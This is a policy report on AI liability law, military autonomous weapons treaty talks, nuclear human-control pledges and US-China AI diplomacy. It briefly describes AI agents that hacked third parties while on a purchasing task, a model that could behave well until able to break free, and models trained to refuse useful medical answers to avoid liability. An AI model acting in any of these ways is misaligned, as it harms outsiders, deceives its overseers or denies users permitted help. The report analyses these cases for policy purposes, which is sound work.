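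The company has even less reason to make the disaster smaller. A safeguard that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $800 million a year on average but save the company nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company can hope to escape liability. His example is a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three levels of safety, with the costs and risks shown in the first columns below. The last two columns add the expected harm, first to everyone and then to the company alone.

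| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with comprehensive measures, but under strict liability the company does best with basic ones. Under a negligence rule, if the court considers advanced measures reasonable, the company can spend $50 million on them and owe nothing after a disaster. That is less than the $60 million total for basic measures, so it upgrades. But if the court requires comprehensive measures, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it goes back to basic ones. In this example, negligence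 can get the company to adopt advanced measures, but not the comprehensive ones that would be best for society.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies before a catastrophe happens. Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation to punish and deter. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been enormous, he would have courts award these damages and base the amount on the size of the risk the company took.

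Suppose the company in the $1 trillion example has one near miss a year, or 1,000 for every catastrophe. If each costs it $1 billion in punitive damages, it would expect to pay $1 billion a year, an amount it can afford and that equals the expected harm. With only 10 near misses for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $100 billion, which is everything the company has. With fewer than 10, the company could not pay a large enough award. The larger the disaster, the more near misses there must be for affordable awards to cover the expected harm. A catastrophe that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion at the value American transport officials put on a life, so there would have to be at least 130 near misses for each one.

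Weil accepts that the remedy fails if near misses are rare, and says governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. Near misses look common for cyberattacks, judging by the break-ins of 2026, but a model might help somebody make a pathogen without any near misses first. Weil also points out that a model that understands its situation well might behave until it could break free, and so would cause no small harms for courts to punish.

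Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. If one expert testifies that a break-in had a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe and another says 0.1%, the first estimate would justify an award ten times as large, and there is little data to show which is right.

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. Nine times the timber merchant's $200,000 loss is $1.8 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. In 2007 the court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and Weil's proposal depends on risks to millions of such people. Courts also normally reserve these awards for malicious or reckless conduct. Congress could instead make developers pay the government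 a fine for near misses. That would avoid some of these rules, though the constitution also bars excessive fines.

### Compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds

Another answer is to make the developer insure against harm that it couldn't pay for. If the company in the $1 trillion example had to buy full cover, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year. The company would then pay for the whole risk every year, whether or not a disaster happened, and could lower the premium by becoming safer. Before selling the cover, the insurer would want to inspect the company's safeguards, as insurers do with boilers.

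Nobody will sell insurance against AI catastrophes today. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives two reasons. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for these events, and the largest losses could exceed any insurer's capital.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps what they owe in total. Keith reports that panellists at a congressional event in October discussed copying this scheme for AI. A shared fund would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear scheme provides roughly $16 billion, which would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss. Weil objects to the cap because it leaves a company with no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. He thinks caps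 make sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent accidents.

AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which the entity pays out. Otherwise, they get it back at the end of the term. An independent index would grade each developer's safety, and developers with worse grades would pay more interest.

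The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a return of 10% to 14% because the risk is so hard to judge. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to the proposal. Even $5 billion is only 0.5% of $1 trillion, so the bonds would do little for the victims of a real catastrophe. Their main use would be to put a public price on each company's risk, which could still influence boards and shareholders. But that price would only be as good as the safety index, which would rely on the same immature tests that evaluators use.

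Defining a disaster is also difficult. If a court has to find the developer liable before the money is paid out, victims could wait years. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources, would be faster, but that event might happen without much harm, or might not happen in a real disaster.

### The case against relying on liability

Ramakrishnan defends tort law as a backstop but calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". His most important argument is that liability can discourage developers from testing their models for dangers. If a developer finds a danger, anyone who later sues can use the test results to help prove that the model can cause the harm. The results also show that the company knew, which exposes it to punitive damages. A company that never runs the test has less evidence to hand over.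 Makers of toxic chemicals face the same incentive, but regulators can order them to run tests. Society relies heavily on AI developers to discover what their own models can do, so it has more to lose if they stop testing.

Even under strict liability, the victim still has to prove which model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, its logs may show that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model was used, so publishing can cost the developer less even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence, the developer at least has to worry that a jury will consider publication careless.

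Ramakrishnan's argument has decent replies. If a developer avoids a test that its competitors run, a jury has good evidence of carelessness. Legislators can also require tests and incident reports, and an embedded evaluator could find the danger even if the company didn't want to know about it. Ramakrishnan urgently wants rules like these. His argument therefore supports combining liability with outside evaluation rather than dropping liability.

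He also worries that companies would stop doing useful things. Suppose that answering a question about safe doses of a medicine is worth 10 cents to society, earns the developer 1 cent, and causes 3 cents of harm on average because a few people misuse the answer. Society gains 7 cents from each answer, but a strictly liable developer loses 2 cents and will train its model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the harm if the answer was reasonable. Weil replies that governments should subsidise AI's wider benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer gets a general subsidy whether or not its model answers a particular question, so it still saves 2 cents by refusing.

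I think this argument is convincing for medical advice and other ordinary uses. It is weaker against strict liability for unprompted break-ins, because hardly anyone benefits when an agent assigned to buy timber hacks strangers.

Mark Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect. Many people already have health insurance that covers an injury. If the developer is also liable, it buys its own insurance against the same injury and adds the cost to its prices. For example, if strict liability prevented $2 of injuries per customer per year but added $5 to the price, customers would be $3 worse off.

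This objection also depends on the type of harm, and is strongest for ordinary injuries to a company's own customers, who pay the higher prices. The timber merchant isn't a customer, and health insurance won't restore its records. A catastrophe could also overwhelm the victims' insurers. Geistfeld's argument therefore supports limiting strict liability to very large harms or harm to outsiders, as some of the proposals below do.

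Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would rely more on contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms for each business use, so that a florist would get more generous cover than a hospital. The scheme would shield participating developers from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but those outsiders would then depend on terms they had no part in negotiating. Ball doesn't offer the scheme as a solution to catastrophes. He thinks liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

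### American bills

Congress has passed no general law on AI liability. The proposals would change different parts of the merchant's case.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would establish in law that AI is a product. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that victims could sue in federal court over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, or under strict liability. A victim alleging a defective design would have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, though circumstantial evidence could support a claim that the product was defective. The definition of a developer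 in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary includes anyone who builds a system for their own commercial use, so the bill might also cover models that a company runs only internally.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, is broader. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it covers financial and reputational harm as well as physical damage, so the merchant could bring a claim even if the agent had only copied its prices. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim wouldn't have to show that a better one existed.

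Two proposals from October respond more directly to agents that misbehave:

- **The CLAIM Act**, a House draft from Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The merchant is exactly such a third party.
- **The AI Agent Accountability Act**, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would make developers liable under computer-crime law if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil.

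In a case like the one involving Hugging Face, prosecutors could easily show that OpenAI knew its agents could hack, since it was testing how well they could do so. The two sides would argue about whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

The SAFE AI Act, the draft that would put government evaluators inside companies, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. That would cover the timber merchant but not medical advice to a willing user.

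The strictest proposal for catastrophes comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) contains a template bill for legislatures that would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, and the bill would void contracts that pushed the cost onto customers.

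The high threshold avoids most of Ramakrishnan's worries about everyday uses. But the bill would apply to the disasters that developers are least likely to be able to pay for. It would strongly deter a $10 billion disaster, which the largest companies could survive, but only weakly deter a $1 trillion one. It also wouldn't cover near misses such as the Hugging Face attack, the cases Weil most wants courts to use.

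States can act without Congress. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, a Rhode Island bill would hold developers liable for injuries to non-users if the same behaviour by a person would be considered negligent or intentional. The developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed the opposite, a federal law that would shield AI developers from liability and override state liability laws. PYMNTS reports that it would cover only AI that licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, and only if the developer published key design specifications. This condition would give developers a reason to disclose more about their models, an incentive that Ramakrishnan finds missing from tort law. But injured patients and clients would lose a possible claim against the developer.

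### The European Union

The EU planned two liability laws for AI but adopted only one. In 2022 the European Commission proposed the other, an AI Liability Directive, to help victims prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Victims who want to prove fault therefore still depend on each country's own law.

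The law that survived is a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

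A developer can still generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers are often surprised by what their models do. The directive also compensates only individuals, and excludes data they use for work. A European could claim for family photographs deleted by an agent, but a timber merchant could not claim for lost order records.

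## Two views on military AI: a new treaty or the existing law of war

Lawsuits do little to restrain armies. American law bars most claims against the government over what its forces do in combat, and courts often protect a contractor that built a weapon to the government's specifications. The main limits on armies come from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. States disagree about whether AI weapons also need their own treaty.

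### Three military uses of AI

The first use is in autonomous weapon systems, which choose their own targets. Some are decades old, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles arriving too fast for a sailor to react. Newer ones include drones that circle an area looking for vehicles. The Turkish news site Anews points out that not all of these weapons use AI, and that a remotely flown drone isn't autonomous if a person decides when it fires.

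Other software proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had listed about 37,000 people in Gaza. According to Lagona's retelling in *A Race Without Rules*, they said an officer often spent about 20 seconds checking a target, enough to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the software a database for cross-checking intelligence. American forces also used target-proposing software in the 2026 war on Iran.

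The third use is in nuclear command. AI could analyse warnings of an attack, recommend a response or, in the extreme case, launch one.

The CCW talks deal only with autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed to describe these as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Lavender would probably fall outside this description if an officer approved every strike, even after only a brief review.

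It is unclear exactly which systems the text covers. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that a distant sensor or a data-analysis program might now count as part of a weapon because it could supply one with targets. The group's chair also stated for the record that what a weapon can do matters, whatever its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he distinguished a weapon sent against one particular formation that an officer has identified from a weapon that chooses among all targets of some type, which the text clearly covers.

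Diplomats have paid more attention to other military AI since 2023, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, but they have produced only non-binding texts. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a statement of principles on human control and risk assessment. BTW Media reports that the United States and China declined to sign.

### What the law of war requires

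Three rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

- **Distinction.** Armed forces may attack fighters and military objects, but not civilians or civilian objects. They may not use a weapon that they can't aim at one rather than the other.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precaution.** They must do what is feasible to check their targets and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other two rules.

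Suppose a commander releases 20 attack drones over a stretch of road for an hour, with orders to destroy army trucks. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The drones recognise 9 in 10 army trucks and mistake 1 in 100 civilian trucks for army ones. If 10 army trucks and 20 civilian trucks pass, the drones will hit 9 army trucks on average, and about one mission in five will hit a civilian truck. If 1,000 civilian trucks pass instead, the drones will hit about 10 of them, more than the average of 9 army trucks hit.

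The law sets no maximum error rate, but using the weapon on the busy road would be very hard to defend under the rule of distinction, while using it on the quiet road might be lawful. The legality of the same weapon can therefore change over the day as traffic changes. A commander who doesn't know how much traffic to expect can't apply the rule properly.

Proportionality is harder because this commander has to weigh an hour of strikes in advance, rather than each one just before it happens, as a pilot can. If an army truck parks beside a school after 40 minutes, it is still a military target, but destroying it could kill dozens of children. Either the drones must recognise the school and hold their fire, or the commander must choose a road without a school beforehand.

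As a precaution, the commander could watch the road through the drones' cameras and recall them if necessary. That fails if the enemy jams the radio link, so the drones might need to stop attacking whenever they lose contact. Limiting the mission to a smaller area or a shorter time would also help, because less can change before it ends.

Some targets are more likely than others to become illegal to attack before the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps interpret the law of war, gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. A tank will still be a military object an hour later, but a soldier can surrender or be badly wounded in seconds, after which it is illegal to attack him.

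### The case for a treaty

The ICRC's first worry is unpredictability. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it warns that users probably won't know who or what their weapon will strike, or when and where, so they can hardly weigh the harm it might do. It therefore wants an explicit ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

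The ICRC's second worry is about weapons that target people. According to its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of illegal killing, including of soldiers who are surrendering. The ICRC also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of these weapons. It would ban those triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", the words the 1997 landmine treaty uses to describe an anti-personnel mine.

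The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. On the road in the example, the commander could still send drones after army trucks if the other rules allowed it. Sending them after soldiers on foot, or after buses that might be carrying soldiers, would be illegal even on an otherwise empty road. Commanders would have fewer difficult judgments to make.

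The third worry is accountability. If the drones hit a school bus, the commander may truthfully deny having expected it, and the programmers never chose the target. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so perhaps nobody could be convicted. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups warn that autonomous weapons will erode accountability this way. They are right about criminal guilt, but the state would still be responsible under international law for what its forces did, and a commander who recklessly released the drones could still face trial. A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring armies to keep records and name the officer responsible for each release.

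Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also objects on ethical grounds to machines deciding to kill people. The coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement. Austria, one of the leading supporters, makes the more practical argument that without common rules, countries will interpret the existing law in increasingly different ways.

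### The case for relying on existing law

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that the law of war applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also asked that each state decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

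The United States agrees that existing law covers these weapons but is more interested in explaining how. At the same meeting, it asked for several more years of expert work on how the rules apply and how states should follow them. It has resisted turning human control into a new legal duty. When the experts discussed requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the United States replied that the law of war contained no such requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia and Israel also opposed the phrase.

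The drone example gives this view some support. The existing rules prohibited using the drones on the busy road without mentioning AI. They also treated the quiet road differently, which a ban on a whole type of weapon might not do. But the rules left a wide range of cases to the commander's judgment, and an army that keeps its error rates secret can defend almost any decision in that range.

Autonomy might also save civilians. In a 2018 working paper, the United States told the CCW experts that autonomous features could make weapons more accurate, switch off munitions that had not hit a target in time, and reduce the need for soldiers to shoot quickly in self-defence. Drones that pick out army trucks would do less damage to a village than an artillery barrage on the road through it. However, cheaper and more precise weapons may lead armies to attack more often. If each strike killed half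 as many civilians but an army carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

Supporters of existing law also fear that rivals would cheat on a new treaty. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has described governments as in a "prisoner's dilemma", because none wants to limit its own forces in a way that a less careful enemy could exploit. Cheating would be easy, since a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

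This is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could enforce a treaty, but a treaty could still be useful, because much of the law of war works without inspectors. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, for example, has none. Armies train their soldiers to follow the law and usually want allies to see them as lawful. A ban would be weakest, and the fear of cheating greatest, where autonomy gives a big advantage in battle.

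Smaller military powers have further concerns. India doesn't want a treaty to stigmatise the technology or obstruct civilian research, and says countries face different threats. Turkey told the experts that their work should not lead to a binding agreement. It also rejects any reading of "human judgment" that would require constant direct control of a weapon.

### What American policy allows

The Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon, so nobody has to approve each target.

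Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them. They check that each weapon has passed realistic tests, can keep to the time and area its commander intended, and complies with the law of war. The 20 drones in the example would need both reviews, but a gun that defends a ship against missiles under an operator's supervision would not.

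The directive doesn't forbid fully autonomous weapons, even those that target people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Software that proposes targets isn't a weapon under the directive, so it doesn't go through the reviews. The lack of a ban is one reason Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about autonomous weapons.

The department can also rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress. It only has to notify Congress within 30 days of a change. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, President Trump promised in his 2025 security strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a plan in January 2026 to accelerate military AI.

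### What the experts agreed

The CCW expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 by settling on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The elements describe an autonomous weapon and confirm that the law of war applies and that following it requires control and human judgment. They also cover how states should reduce risks over a weapon's lifetime and who is responsible for its use. The group deliberately left open whether an agreement would be binding.

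Delegates cut a good deal from the text in the final week. The July draft had set out in four sub-paragraphs how people should exercise control, and the ICRC had asked states to keep that level of detail. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the report significantly watered down.

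These cuts weaken the claim that existing law only needs clarifying. A requirement to check targets is a fairly modest way of applying the rule of precaution, yet two of the main defenders of existing law would not accept it even in a non-binding text. They may have feared that it would later become binding, or that it would rule out weapons they already plan to use.

In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution that called for states to negotiate an agreement. A milder resolution a year earlier, in 2025, won 156 votes and asked only that the experts complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but the vote showed that few states still withheld their support.

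### The November conference

The CCW's members meet for a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November and had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A clear majority supported a proposal with a later deadline of 2028.

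Support from a majority was not enough, because any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. Russia began by blocking the agenda, which led to the cancellation of formal meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal then shrank:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark words that not everyone accepts. Somebody had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
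2. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument", which might or might not be binding.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by 3:30 both had gone.

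The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Any member can also block that recommendation.

Løvold works for an organisation that supports a treaty, and blames the United States almost as much as Russia. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled on purpose while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The United States was still also unwilling to commit to a binding treaty, and Human Rights Watch's Bonnie Docherty criticised an American proposal to spend five years on the next stage. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency, names Israel as a third opponent.

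The Guardian also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France was probably more flexible, since it had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. China was open to a new protocol, but this may commit it to little, since in 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that combined several extreme features, including being impossible to switch off.

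The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, since members had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But they have postponed the hardest question to 2028, when Russia will have the same veto and armies will have had two more years to build the weapons.

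### A treaty without the objectors

The convention contains one way around a veto. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference on it open to all states. A majority is 65 members, and in August Stop Killer Robots counted 66 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

That is a very thin margin, and some of the 66 may want negotiations only if the main military powers take part. The conference would also have to decide how to adopt a protocol, and Russia could attend and argue over the procedure, as it did in November. Any protocol the conference adopted would bind only the states that joined it.

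States could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or hold their own conference, as they did for landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to write one separately. 122 states signed it 14 months later, in December 1997. A similar process produced the ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

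The landmine treaty had a large effect even though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines almost disappeared. But the treaty has proved fragile under threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left since late 2025 because they fear a Russian invasion and want mines for their borders.

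An autonomous weapons treaty would start with a similar weakness. It would also restrict a technology that many armies expect to decide future battles, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, whereas most armies could manage without mines. A treaty without the main military powers could still stop its members from buying autonomous weapons or making parts for them. South Africa wants binding rules, but it warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW, because rival processes could deepen the divisions.

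### Military exemptions in civilian AI laws

Most civilian rules on frontier AI do not cover military use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar exemption. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, leaves out national defence and lets its members exempt national security work.

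The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military purposes. A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and an army must still follow the Act for the version it sells to hospitals, but a version built only for the army is exempt, and so is the army's use of it.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers even if they have military customers, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A developer's safety framework must therefore consider the risk of a criminal using its model to kill more than 50 people, though it doesn't have to consider lawful uses by the Pentagon that could kill as many.

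Governments have understandable reasons for these exemptions. A civilian regulator may not have the clearance to examine a secret weapon, and EU members have largely kept control of national security. Under the exemptions, though, an evaluator with legal powers over a company's public model may have none over the military version.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments agree more about nuclear weapons, at least in principle. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. Congress has also declared it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for a person to act before the country uses a nuclear weapon.

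These are political statements without inspections, and governments have been reluctant to go further. A UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed a General Assembly committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia both voted against it, although the United States had already accepted the principle of human control.

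The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge stronger than the one between Biden and Xi. A president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack, and would depend on what the warning system showed. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had filtered the data and produced a high-confidence warning, a person would still have made the decision, but might have had much less reason to doubt the alarm.

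## Whether rivals could agree to slow down and check each other

Opponents of a slowdown mostly doubt that China would join one, or expect it to cheat if it did. Supporters reply that the US and Chinese governments both fear losing control of AI, and that a large training run is hard to hide. The two countries started talking in 2026, but neither has accepted a limit on development, and engineers have built only some of the tools that inspectors would need to check compliance with one.

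### What binds states today

No international agreement in force limits how capable an AI model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it. The table shows the main efforts so far and whether each makes any state do something it would not otherwise do.

| Effort | Status in late 2026 | New duty on any state |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | None yet |
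| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Both running | None |
| AI summit declarations | Political statements | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six states and ten companies | None, only voluntary promises |
| UN Secretary-General's proposal, 23 November | A request for a framework within a year | None |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Agreed in September, details unpublished | A political promise to keep talking |

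The convention comes closest to binding anyone. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted it in 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that countries joining the convention would have to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions and make AI systems more transparent, for instance by identifying AI-generated content. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the United States, Britain and Japan among the signatories, but not China or Russia. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it.

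The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. If four more signatories ratified tomorrow, the convention would take effect in April 2027. Even then it might change little, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its existing AI Act.

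The UN's panel of 40 scientists reports on AI's risks and benefits, and a UN dialogue gives every country a chance to discuss them. The dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The panel could help governments agree on how large a danger is, but it cannot inspect a company or tell a state what to do. The United States opposed the panel's creation.

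The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted. In Paris in February 2025, China was among 61 countries that endorsed "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain were not, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The signatures partly reflect each government's politics at the time, and they have not committed either country to slowing anything down.

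The Paris Call is more specific. Its company signatories promise to publish their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and have a way to switch them off. Governments promise to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of these promises. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the EU's code of practice, which includes many of the same measures, so the Call adds little to what they had already promised.

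Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed an international declaration on AI safety and security, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the meeting, but the United States didn't sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement contains no timetable or penalties. None of the promises limits how capable a model may become.

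Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more. In Barbados, he called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. But he cannot make states negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December. He said he would urge his successor to make the issue a priority.

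### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Officials held the first round in September. Later that month, in Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue.

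The channel would be useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, Beijing would need a way to learn that the break-in wasn't deliberate. But it is unclear what counts as an incident or who answers the call, as the investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A hotline also wouldn't slow development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

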